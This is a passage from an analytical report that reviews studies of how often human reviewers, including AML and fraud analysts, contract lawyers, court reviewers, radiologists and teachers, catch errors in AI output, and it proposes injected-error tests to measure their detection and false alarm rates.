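For a master's thesis, Bagashvili (2025), in *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, tested 52 of the roughly 60 AML employees at a bank in Georgia. Each of them did four tasks:

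- summarise the important clauses of a contract in Slovak
- write a company profile in English from a Russian document
- look for negative news about a company
- check the background of a person who wanted to open an account

Half of the employees used a language-model tool for the first and third tasks and worked manually on the other two. The other half did the reverse. The table shows averages across all four tasks.

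| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 13.8 minutes | 28.5 minutes |
| Accuracy | 83.9% | 78.3% |
| Corrections needed per task | 0.71 | 1.23 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.23 | 3.20 |

With AI, the employees worked about twice as fast and were 5.6 percentage points more accurate (95% interval about 1 to 10 points). Both results are encouraging for a bank that wants help with foreign documents. But none of the four tasks involved a transaction alert, so nobody had to decide whether to follow a recommendation to close one.

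Bagashvili describes no injected errors and does not report how often the AI was wrong. The AI probably made some mistakes, since one participant complained that AI tools sometimes lose context and that fixing their errors takes extra effort. The experiment tested staff and software together, and without a record of what the AI produced for each task, readers can't tell whether a mistake in the finished work came from the AI or the employee. They therefore can't calculate how often staff detected or corrected the AI's errors. The "corrections" in the table are changes the work needed after review, whatever the source of the mistake.

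Employees who spent longer on an AI-assisted task tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.44), while the link was much weaker for manual tasks (0.16). Careful employees may have been catching the AI's mistakes. It is just as possible that the AI did best on the longer tasks, and the thesis doesn't give results by task.

The thesis also gives conflicting descriptions of its study design. The abstract describes five tasks and separate groups with and without AI, while the methods chapter describes four tasks, with every participant working both with and without AI. The published analysis fits the methods chapter, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat the figures with some caution.

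### Experiments with fraud analysts

Payment fraud has better ground truth than money laundering, because a cardholder who notices a strange payment usually complains. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional fraud analysts review real transactions from an online retailer. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with a model's fraud score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation listing the six features that had most influenced the score. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

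In 2024 Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues ran a more realistic version with the same three analysts (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*). They reduced the share of fraud from 50% to 15%, the actual rate, and let the analysts escalate doubtful transactions to a senior colleague. Several of these researchers also worked for Feedzai. The ranges in the table cover three methods of generating explanations.

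| Experiment | Shown to analysts | Fraud caught | Legitimate transactions rejected | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues | Data only | 36% | 16% | 62% | 60 seconds |
| Jesus and colleagues | Data and score | 25% | 20% | 51% | 45 seconds |
| Jesus and colleagues | Data, score and explanation | 26–31% | 10–13% | 57–60% | 43–50 seconds |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Data only | 49% | 19% | 77% | 79 seconds |
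| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Data and score | 49% | 12% | 82% | 51 seconds |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Data, score and explanation | 38–41% | 8–12% | 81–83% | 58–67 seconds |

The score lowered accuracy almost to chance in the first experiment. It raised accuracy in the second, but only because the analysts rejected fewer legitimate transactions. Approving every transaction in the second experiment would have given 85% accuracy, higher than the analysts achieved under any condition. Neither experiment found a statistically reliable change in the share of fraud caught.

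Analysts decided faster when they saw the score, by 25% in the first experiment and 35% in the second. In the second, they also escalated only 2.2% of transactions, compared with 5.9% without the score, and felt more confident in their decisions. Practice may explain some of these differences, because everyone worked without the score first.

Explanations made the analysts even more confident but no better at the job. Analysts made similar decisions when shown randomly chosen features instead of real explanations. This is a reason for caution at the European bank, where Gerlings and Constantiou proposed better explanations as one remedy for bias, because an explanation may only make an analyst more confident in closing a suspicious alert.

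Both experiments tested the analysts and the software together, but neither measured how well analysts catch wrong AI advice. The researchers injected no errors and did not report separate results for fraudulent transactions with misleadingly low scores. Most of the transactions came from the middle of the score range, where the model was unsure. In the retailer's live system, the software approved 82% of transactions without human review because they scored below 500 out of 1,000. The experiments left out any fraud among those transactions, which is the closest equivalent to a suspicious alert that AI closes by itself.

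### A test with practising analysts

A bank could fill the gap by adding prepared alerts to its normal workload, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Suppose it has 40 analysts who each review 30 recommendations a day to close alerts, for 60 working days, and errors are as common as in the worked example. Each analyst would then review 1,800 ordinary recommendations, about ten of which would be wrong.

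The testers would first prepare 40 suspicious cases, some adapted from confirmed laundering and some invented, and 20 innocent ones. Three senior investigators would judge every case without seeing any AI output, and the testers would replace any case on which they disagreed. The AI's summary would contain a false statement in half of the suspicious cases and leave out the decisive fact in the other half.

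Each analyst would receive 20 of the suspicious cases over the 60 days. Ten, chosen at random, would carry the wrong recommendation to close, and the other ten would arrive without any AI output to provide the unaided baseline. The bank would also have to withhold AI output from some ordinary alerts, or the prepared ones without it would stand out. The analyst would also receive the 20 innocent cases with a correct recommendation to close, to measure the false alarm rate. The prepared cases would add about 2% to the workload and raise the error prevalence from 0.56% to only about 1.1%.

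The test would produce 400 judgments of wrong recommendations, ten from each analyst and ten on each case. If judgments by the same analyst have a correlation of 0.1, and so do judgments of the same case, the effective sample is much smaller:

design effect = 1 + 9 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.8

effective sample = 400 / 2.8 = 143

If the detection rate were 40%, the 95% interval would run from about 32% to 48%. That is precise enough for a bank to determine whether its analysts catch most of the AI's errors, but not to rank individual analysts, who would each have judged only ten wrong recommendations. Using the test to discipline staff would also encourage them to escalate everything.

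Testers should record analysts' written doubts as well as their final decisions, to report error detection and correction separately. A log of the records each analyst opened would show whether they looked beyond the AI's summary.

A small team outside the analysts' department would keep the list of prepared alerts and withdraw each one after the analyst decided on it, before anyone contacted a customer or filed a false suspicious activity report. The team would also have to choose cases that analysts can judge from the bank's own records. An analyst who looked up an invented company in a public register would find nothing, and might escalate the alert for that reason alone.

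The bank could then give the same cases to a different group of analysts in a laboratory session where 30% of the AI's recommendations are wrong. Comparing the two groups' detection rates would show how much laboratory sessions overstate performance in ordinary work. Gabani notes that such studies are hard to publish without revealing details criminals could use, but a bank could publish its detection and false alarm rates while keeping the cases secret.

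## Lawyers checking AI contract review

Contract-review tools mark risky clauses, summarise terms or propose edits for a lawyer to approve. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which practising contract lawyers checked such output containing injected errors. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines New York's court rules on AI, which depend heavily on careful human review. It notes that research on legal AI measures how often the tools fail but not how likely a lawyer is to catch the failure. The available evidence comes mostly from contests between lawyers and software, experiments with law students, and court cases over invented citations.

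### Three errors in one clause

Suppose a software supplier asks its lawyer to review a contract that contains this invented clause:

> The Supplier's total liability under this agreement shall not exceed the fees paid in the 12 months before the claim. This limit does not apply to breaches of confidentiality.

The customer pays £20,000 a month, so the cap is £240,000. The second sentence is a carve-out, an exception that exposes the supplier to unlimited liability if it leaks the customer's confidential information. The table shows three errors that a tester could inject.

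| Injected error | AI output | What the supplier would wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong liability cap | "The cap is three months' fees." | It can lose at most £60,000 |
| Missing carve-out | "The cap is 12 months' fees." | A leak can cost it at most £240,000 |
| Risky clause marked as standard | "Standard clause, no action needed." | It has nothing to negotiate |

The lawyer can catch the wrong cap by comparing one number with the clause. To notice the missing carve-out, the lawyer has to read the clause to the end, because everything the summary does include is accurate. The lawyer may not open the clause labeled "standard" at all, since such labels are meant to show which clauses need less attention.

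The label is also the hardest of the three to score, because whether a clause is standard depends on the client's negotiating policy, which companies often write down in a "playbook". A supplier that routinely accepts unlimited liability for leaks would have no reason to object to this clause, so the testers need the playbook to know which label is correct.

For the other two errors, the right answer is in the contract. *LegalHalluLens* (2026), an audit of AI models that extract clauses, uses 510 commercial contracts in which experts have marked 41 types of clause. It warns that if a reviewer misses an invented liability cap, the company may rely on this "false risk ceiling" for months. Reporting a real cap without its carve-out would have the same effect.

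Williams argues that a lawyer can find an omission only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to do. This is a bigger problem for court filings, where the missing item could be any relevant case, than for contracts, where the lawyer can read the whole document. Reading the whole contract, however, uses up much of the time the tool saved.

### Contests between lawyers and AI

The best-known studies of AI contract review compare lawyers with software. In 2018 LawGeex released a study of the contract-review software it sells, according to Above the Law's *Study Confirms* (2018). Twenty experienced US lawyers and the software reviewed the same five non-disclosure agreements, and senior academic lawyers wrote the model answers. Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* reports that the lawyers averaged 85% accuracy and the software 94%. The two best lawyers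 reached 95%, but one lawyer found only 55% of the issues in one agreement.

Onit, another vendor, compared language models with junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers on ten procurement contracts. Law360 reports that the outsourced reviewers were best at locating issues and that several models beat the junior lawyers. Senior lawyers' answers served as the benchmark, so the comparison couldn't measure how often senior lawyers are wrong, although they are the most likely to sign off on an AI tool's work.

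A 2025 benchmark by LegalBenchmarks.ai compared lawyers and AI tools at drafting. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports that in-house lawyers with an average of ten years' experience produced reliable first drafts 56.7% of the time. The best of 13 AI tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 73.3% of the time, and the best lawyer 70%, a difference of one task out of 30. The study assessed 450 drafts, or 15 per task, so if each tool wrote one draft per task, lawyers wrote only two. LawNext names no sponsor, though a company called HumanSignal supported the evaluation.

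These contests tested lawyers and AI separately, so they don't show how many of the AI's errors a lawyer would catch. Suppose a set of contracts contains 100 issues and the AI finds 94. A lawyer who reads the contracts as carefully as the LawGeex participants did, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would find about five of the other six. A lawyer who checks only the AI's list would find none of them. Nick Whitehouse of Onit told Law360 that the models' lower accuracy would have minimal consequences as long as legal professionals used them to augment human review, but Onit's contest had not tested that.

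The contests offer a rough baseline for lawyers working without AI. If accuracy in the LawGeex contest means the share of issues found, experienced lawyers missed about 15% of them. That figure applies only to the five agreements in the contest, and lawyers may miss more in ordinary work. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who helped to choose the issues, pointed out that the participants were fully focused and not rushed.

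Lawyers also miss risks that AI tools flag. In the 2025 benchmark's high-risk drafting tasks, the specialised legal tools gave explicit risk warnings in 83% of drafts, and the lawyers gave none. A lawyer who ignored these tools' warnings out of distrust could therefore make the contract worse.

Another vendor's figure is less useful as a baseline. Spellbook's *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors* offers its count as a proxy for how much people miss. One loan agreement, for example, set the borrowing limit at $1,560,000 in words and $1,750,000 in figures. But the count covers only errors left in the filed contracts, so it doesn't show how many the lawyers had already caught.

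### Experiments with law students

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 US law students answer questions about three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The students received a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of the text, both or neither. Highlighting alone cut the average time from about 22 minutes to 16. Accuracy was between 85.4% and 87.7% in all four groups.

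The experiment can't show what students do when AI assistance is wrong, because the researchers deliberately excluded poor output by using only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both rated ready for publication. Of 100 summaries, 58 met that standard and nine satisfied neither attorney. Nielsen and colleagues call the effect of AI mistakes a key subject for future research, and the rejected summaries could supply real errors for it. The students also used an older Thomson Reuters tool, in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

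Two small studies did involve legal professionals, but neither measured how many errors they caught. Nielsen and colleagues describe one in which two attorneys checked the same tool's summaries. Highlighting cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint, but the study did not measure quality numerically, so it is unclear whether the faster checks were as thorough. In the other, four intellectual-property lawyers saved a lot of time by using AI to check dataset licences, but the researchers did not quantify any change in accuracy.

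The trial *AI-Powered Lawyering* tested more recent tools. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that 127 law students took part and that AI substantially improved the quality of work on four of the six assignments. One assignment was to draft a non-disclosure agreement, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources.

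vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) reports that Vincent AI produced fewer hallucinations than o1-preview and fewer even than the students. vLex sells Vincent AI, so this comparison deserves some caution. The graders probably counted hallucinations only in the students' finished work, in which case the trial, like the one at the Georgian bank, gives no detection rate.

### Checking AI recommendations on default judgments

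*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published test of legal reviewers. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The researchers built an AI assistant that checked debt-collection cases in Los Angeles against seven legal requirements. It recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each part of a requirement and linked its reasons to quotations from the case files, which averaged about 55 pages.

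After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant, with up to ten minutes per case. The ground truth was the majority view of three trained annotators. Across the seven requirements, error rates were about 12% for students working alone, 7% for the assistant alone, and 6% for students using the assistant. The assisted students also took 26% less time per requirement.

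Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and the published accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how often they rejected good advice. Each group made 204 reviews of seven requirements, or 1,428 judgments:

wrong recommendations by the assistant ≈ 104

wrong judgments by students using it ≈ 90

If the students caught more than half of the 104 wrong recommendations (a detection rate above 50%), they accepted fewer than 52, so at least 38 of their 90 errors came from rejecting correct recommendations. Their false alarm rate was therefore between about 3% and 7%.

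This is encouraging, particularly because the errors were the assistant's own and only about 7% of its recommendations were wrong, far fewer than in most of the radiology experiments. Students still showed some automation bias, accepting some wrong recommendations on requirements that the unaided group had judged correctly. Requirements left unfinished at the time limit counted as satisfied, so some apparent misses may have occurred because students ran out of time.

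Court staff would probably catch fewer defects than the students did. The Los Angeles court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. The court granted all 92 requests for default judgment in one sample, including six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. In the experiment, unaided students rejected eight of 11 cases with such defects, but they had a checklist and more than twice as long per case. A contract lawyer with a deadline may be closer to the court attorneys' position than to the students'.

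### Recall in legal document review

Williams identifies technology-assisted review as one area where lawyers do have good evidence about software errors. It uses software to select relevant documents from the large collection of files that each side in a lawsuit may have to search. Lawyers judge the selection by its recall (the share of relevant documents it includes) and its precision (the share of selected documents that are relevant).

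To estimate recall, reviewers also have to sample the documents the software rejected. Suppose it selects 2,000 of 10,000 documents and 60% of those are relevant. Reviewers then read 500 of the 8,000 rejected documents and find five relevant ones.

relevant documents selected = 60% × 2,000 = 1,200

relevant documents missed ≈ 5/500 × 8,000 = 80

recall ≈ 1,200 / (1,200 + 80) = 94%

The estimate is imprecise because the reviewers found only five missed documents. The 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 34 to 186, which puts recall between 87% and 97%.

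The same method would work for some contract reviews. A company buying a competitor might use AI to search thousands of contracts for clauses that let customers leave after a takeover, and its lawyers could read a random sample of the contracts the AI did not flag. The method is less suited to checking a summary of a single contract, because there is no large set of rejected documents to sample.

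The people who label the sample can make mistakes too. Williams cites a 2011 article by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, who argue that technology-assisted review can be more effective than having people read everything. If the reviewers overlook relevant documents in the sample, they will overestimate the software's recall. Having two people label the sample independently would reveal some of those mistakes.

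### Invented citations in court filings

Many court cases show AI errors getting past human reviewers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US court sanctioned lawyers for citing fictitious cases. Williams reports that a public database had logged more than 2,290 incidents of AI hallucination in legal proceedings by mid-2026. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that hallucinations were still appearing in filings by prominent law firms in April 2026.

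A formal duty to check did not always prevent these errors. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed hallucinated material. In *Campos*, opposing counsel challenged a lawyer's fabricated citations. The lawyer responded by accusing him of incompetence for failing to find the cases, according to Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*.

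These incidents can't be used to calculate how often lawyers catch invented citations, because nobody counts the ones lawyers delete before filing. Even if each of the 2,290 incidents involved one invented citation and courts found every one that lawyers missed, the database would be consistent with lawyers catching half of about 4,600 or 99% of about 229,000. It also includes filings by people representing themselves, whose mistakes aren't evidence of how well lawyers check.

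The growing number of incidents does not prove that lawyers are checking less carefully, because AI use has grown too. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, with the number rising from year to year. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which the share that detection software flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. Incidents would probably have increased even if lawyers had caught the same share of errors throughout.

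Some lawyers may check more carefully after a bad experience. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed Indian law students about their checking habits. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times scored 4.2 out of 5 for verification, while those who had never seen one scored 2.8. The researchers suggest that students often start checking because they have come across hallucinations, but students who check more would also find more of them.

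Court cases also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove, such as citations to nonexistent cases, which anyone with a legal database can check. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) considered misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations harder to detect. One described AI research tools that cited real cases for principles those cases did not support.

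Errors in contract review are less likely to come to light than citation errors. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check each other's citations, but the other party to a contract may never see the AI summary. If the supplier's lawyer approves the wrong liability cap, nobody may discover the mistake unless there is a dispute.

### Material for a test with practising lawyers

Such a test is difficult because attorney-client privilege keeps much of lawyers' work closed to researchers, as Nielsen and colleagues point out. Testers can instead use contracts that are already available. The 510 annotated contracts in *LegalHalluLens* would suit tests of wrong caps and missing carve-outs. To test the "standard" label, testers could invent a client with a written playbook.

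Test material already exists for court filings. Liu and colleagues injected errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs to test whether AI could find them. GPT-5 found 84.4%, but its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was only 55.0%. Its precision was therefore about 41%, meaning that roughly three in five of its warnings were false. Giving lawyers the same excerpts would allow researchers to compare their detection and false alarm rates with the AI's.

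Researchers in other fields have run similar tests. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants checked values that an AI had extracted from tables in corporate emissions reports, a task much like checking a liability cap against its clause. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts deliberately wrong scores for student work and randomly labelled each score as human or AI-generated. Testers could label contract summaries in the same way.

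## What raises or lowers the detection rate

An analyst who closes a suspicious alert because the AI recommended it may have skipped the account history, read it without noticing anything odd, or noticed something odd and closed the alert anyway. More time might help an analyst who skipped the history, but would do little for one who read every line and didn't know the laundering method.

A useful remedy raises the detection rate without raising the false alarm rate. If both rise, reviewers may only have become more willing to reject the AI's output.

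### Showing radiologists where to look

The eye-tracking results from Nottingham suggest that radiologists may search an image less thoroughly when the AI has found nothing in it. Bernstein and colleagues tested whether the way a hospital presents AI results changes how often radiologists follow wrong ones. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, with at least a month between sessions, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

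In the first session the radiologists worked alone. In the other three they saw and heard an AI result for each image, either "normal" or "abnormal". The researchers had chosen these results and made 12 wrong, labeling four cancers "normal" and eight healthy patients "abnormal". In one session the radiologists believed the AI results would stay in the patient's file, and in another they believed the hospital would delete them. In the last session the results would stay on file, and a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the AI result was "abnormal". The table covers only the 12 wrong results.

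| Session | Cancers missed when the AI result was "normal" | Healthy patients sent for a CT scan when the AI result was "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

When the AI result was kept on file, AI raised the rate of missed cancers by about 30 percentage points without the box and by 18 points with it.

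That improvement comes from very few readings. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one radiologist who had not fully believed their cover story, which left five. Each read four cases with missed cancers, for a total of 20 readings per session. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, but a drop from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three readings.

It is also odd that the box helped with missed cancers, because it appeared only on images that the AI called abnormal, and none of the four missed cancers had one. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images, leaving the radiologists more attention for these four. Practice could also explain the result, since the box session always came last, after everyone had read each X-ray three times. The sessions were almost four months apart on average, so the radiologists probably did not remember individual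 images, but they may have improved at the task.

The box did not seem to make radiologists reject more correct results. When the AI was right about a cancer, they followed up the cancer more often with the box than without it. If practice is not the explanation, the box passes both parts of the test. A trial in which half of the radiologists had the box session first would help to show whether practice explains the results. The heatmaps in Milan also came last, so they need the same trial.

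### Time pressure

No experiment appears to have varied how long radiologists, AML analysts or contract lawyers had to check an AI output. *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment in which 2,784 people checked values from corporate emissions reports, cites a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time. Goulas and colleagues think time pressure could either increase reliance on the AI or prompt people to trust their own judgment.

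The participants who took longest over the emissions tables caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct values. The researchers didn't assign anyone a pace, so the slower participants may have been more careful or doubtful to begin with. The link was also weak, since time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated until the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other differences.

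Participants averaged 54 seconds on wrong values and 55 on correct ones. A bank therefore should not expect to learn which errors its analysts noticed by logging how long they spend on each alert.

More time should help most where reviewers can't read the whole source. The attorneys at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes for each default judgment case, so they have to rely on a summary or skip most of the file.

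### Reading before the AI output appears

The results from Milan gave little support to having reviewers form an opinion before they see the AI's, which should make disagreements easier to notice. Radiologists followed about a third of the wrong suggestions whether they formed their opinion before or after seeing them, though the comparison is imperfect. The experts in *EduPanel* scored every teaching video before they saw the AI's scores and still caught only 44% of the planted errors.

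Reading a case before seeing the AI's answer may also increase false alarms, because the radiologists Chen and colleagues tested too often kept their initial diagnosis when the AI was right.

In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. If a faint shadow looks harmless to both the radiologist and the AI, the radiologist may count this as two separate reasons to dismiss it, although the same misleading image produced both opinions. Reading the image before seeing the AI's prediction keeps the AI from influencing the radiologist's first opinion, but the radiologist must still judge how much weight to give the AI's agreement.

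AI predictions did not improve these radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information about the case did. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the two properly, hospitals should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. That would avoid the errors radiologists make when combining the two, but nobody would check the AI on the cases it handled.

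Reviewing the material before seeing the AI's output adds more work in some jobs than in others. A radiologist has to look at the mammogram anyway, so assessing it first adds little, but a lawyer with an AI summary would have to read the whole contract first.

### Knowledge and attitudes

Reviewers who look at the evidence still need enough knowledge to recognize an error. The participants in *Bias in the Loop* were crowdworkers in the United States, not accountants or emissions specialists. Every participant saw ten tables from company reports, each paired with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written these values themselves, and they scored participants on the last seven, four of which were wrong.

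Participants caught 82% of the values with a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the values that broke the reporting rules, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. To catch those errors, they had to understand the rules as well as find a number.

Missing knowledge can also cause false alarms. In one table, the AI's value was right, but recognizing this required knowing the difference between two ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants answered correctly. Someone who understood the subject would have been more likely to accept this value and to catch the wrong one in the other table, so better knowledge could raise the detection rate without the usual increase in false alarms.

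Experts can also lack the knowledge needed to catch an error. One biology video in *EduPanel* placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video, although one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake. The experts had teaching experience, but the videos covered biology, physics, mathematics and computer science, and few people could check all four.

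Attitudes to AI predicted performance in the emissions experiment better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The researchers had surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct values. Scepticism helped in this test, where more than half of the scored values were wrong. If only one output in 50 were wrong, the sceptics' extra false alarms could easily outnumber the extra errors they caught.

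Stated distrust isn't a dependable sign of vigilance either. The teachers tested by Goulas and colleagues rated an AI grader as less fair and less competent than a colleague, but they deferred to it more when it was too harsh. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant." A hospital therefore couldn't rely on an attitude survey to select vigilant reviewers.

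Offering a bonus did not clearly improve accuracy in the emissions experiment. Half of the participants could earn £0.75 on top of £1.95 if they were among the most accurate 10%. Perhaps the bonus was too small and hard to win, or participants were already doing their best.

### Explanations

Visibly bad reasons in an explanation could help a reviewer recognise an error. Morey, Rayo and Woods tested explanations in intensive care in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025), and describe the experiment in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses, so the results mainly concern people in training.

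Each participant reviewed ten past cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. They worked with no AI, with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with annotations highlighting relevant vital signs, or with both. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

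These percentages appear to describe how much more concern participants had for emergency patients than for the others. Suppose they gave emergency patients an average of 7 without AI and the others an average of 4, a gap of 3. A result 100% worse would mean no gap, and a result 120% worse would mean slightly more concern for the patients who were not in danger. The figures come from the most misleading predictions, so they show how bad the results can get rather than the effect of a typical wrong prediction.

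Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone helped in some cases and harmed in others, as predictions did, but their effect was weaker. This is discouraging because the annotations pointed to data that participants could check for themselves. According to Morey and colleagues' follow-up analyses, participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions, and lack of effort was not the reason. The AI had struggled with some cases that participants found easy when they worked alone, and its wrong predictions made them worse at those cases.

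Explanations have done little better with professionals. In the two Feedzai experiments, they made fraud analysts more confident but no better at the job. Radiologists in Milan made fewer errors with heatmaps, but practice may explain the improvement. An organisation that adds explanations to its tool should test whether reviewers catch more errors with them.

### Training on AI failures

A general warning, the simplest kind of training, is not enough. *EduPanel* told the experts that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores rather than copy them, yet they missed more than half of the planted errors. Everyone received the same instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have missed more without it.

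There is little evidence on whether lessons reduce over-reliance on AI. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, an online guide to checking AI verdicts, mentions a preprint by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance. That result is weak evidence about the effects of longer professional training.

Encountering the AI's mistakes doesn't necessarily help people catch later ones either. In the emissions experiment, the first three suggestions were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the rest, and this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven. Participants who failed to notice the first three errors had no reason to lower their opinion of the AI, so training that showed people which errors they had missed might work better.

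Megalokonomou takes a similar view, and her team is developing a programme that shows teachers how and when their judgment is likely to fail, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The team has also registered a trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), to test whether contextual and explanatory cues help teachers tell good AI advice from bad. They plan to measure how often teachers follow the advice when it is right and when it is wrong, so the trial should show whether any extra detection comes with more false alarms.

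The obvious material for training radiologists is the tool's own record. Sossavi and colleagues found that their second readers were much worse at correcting false marks on benign masses than on coarse calcium deposits, so a course for similar readers would do better to spend its time on masses than on general facts about AI.

### Doubts that reviewers do not act on

In *EduPanel*, experts caught 44% of the planted errors but revised only 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong, which at first sight suggests that they noticed errors without acting on them.

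These two figures measure different things. The 21% counts changes to the scores experts gave before they saw the AI's. An expert who had given the right score and then disagreed with a planted error had nothing to revise, so the 21% is not a correction rate.

The direction of the experts' revisions matters more. The experts gave 312 ratings on planted errors and changed about 66 of them. The researchers report that 17% were changed towards the planted score and away from the right one, which they call the "misdirection rate". They describe this as a share of revised ratings, which would be about 11 changes, but they compare it with a figure of 16% for all ratings of correct outputs. If the 17% is also a share of all 312 ratings, about 53 of the 66 changes made the score worse.

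The experts' doubts were still informative, since they gave a planted error a lower agreement rating than a correct AI score 77% of the time. *EduPanel* suggests using disagreement as a signal for further review, which would let a reviewer report a doubt without having to resolve it.

A bank could copy this by asking analysts how far they agree with each recommendation to close an alert and sending the low ratings to a second analyst. At the invented bank with 9,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, *EduPanel*'s detection rate of 44% and false alarm rate of 10% would produce:

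suspicious alerts sent on = 44% × 50 = 22

innocent alerts sent on = 10% × 8,950 = 895

The second analyst would have to review about 42 alerts for each suspicious one. That might be worthwhile if the second review were quick, but the rates come from teaching videos and could be quite different for alerts.

### Errors labelled as AI

Goulas and colleagues tested 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's answers with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of the five parts were right. Some teachers saw four correct parts, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, while others saw only one, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or an AI system, and the teachers then gave their own grade.

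The checklist made the error easy to see. Even so, when the grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.38 points if the harsh grade was attributed to a colleague and 1.58 points if it was attributed to an AI. The published figure of 22% for the AI's effect is based on a gap of 0.30 points, after a statistical adjustment for differences between the teachers. Without that adjustment, the gap is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

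Most of the remaining error had little to do with AI. The original grade of 5 was three points too low, and even when a colleague had supposedly made the mistake, the average teacher was still almost 1.5 points from the fair grade. This measure is a distance from the fair grade, so it doesn't show how many teachers left the 5 unchanged.

The label made no statistically significant difference for lenient grades. *EduPanel*'s experts showed a similar asymmetry, catching 51% of the planted scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh, though there were only nine generous errors and 17 harsh ones. A tester who injects only generous errors might therefore overestimate how well reviewers catch harsh ones.

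Goulas and colleagues think that teachers read harshness as a sign of competence, and they attribute about 73% of the AI label's effect to perceived ability. That explanation is shaky because teachers in the same study rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both scenarios, although the difference was smaller when the grade was harsh. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading the work, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

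Hiding the AI label may raise the detection rate for some reviewers, but it could easily lower it for those who are more sceptical of AI than of colleagues, such as the breast-screening readers Sossavi and colleagues tested. Goulas and colleagues also gave teachers only wrong grades, so their experiment can't show whether teachers reject correct grades more often when they come from a colleague than when they come from an AI.

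### Extra work and permanent records

Half of the participants in *Bias in the Loop* could reject a value with one click, and the other half also had to type in the correct value. Those who had to type a correction rejected fewer values. They missed more errors, which the paper emphasises, but they also raised fewer false alarms.

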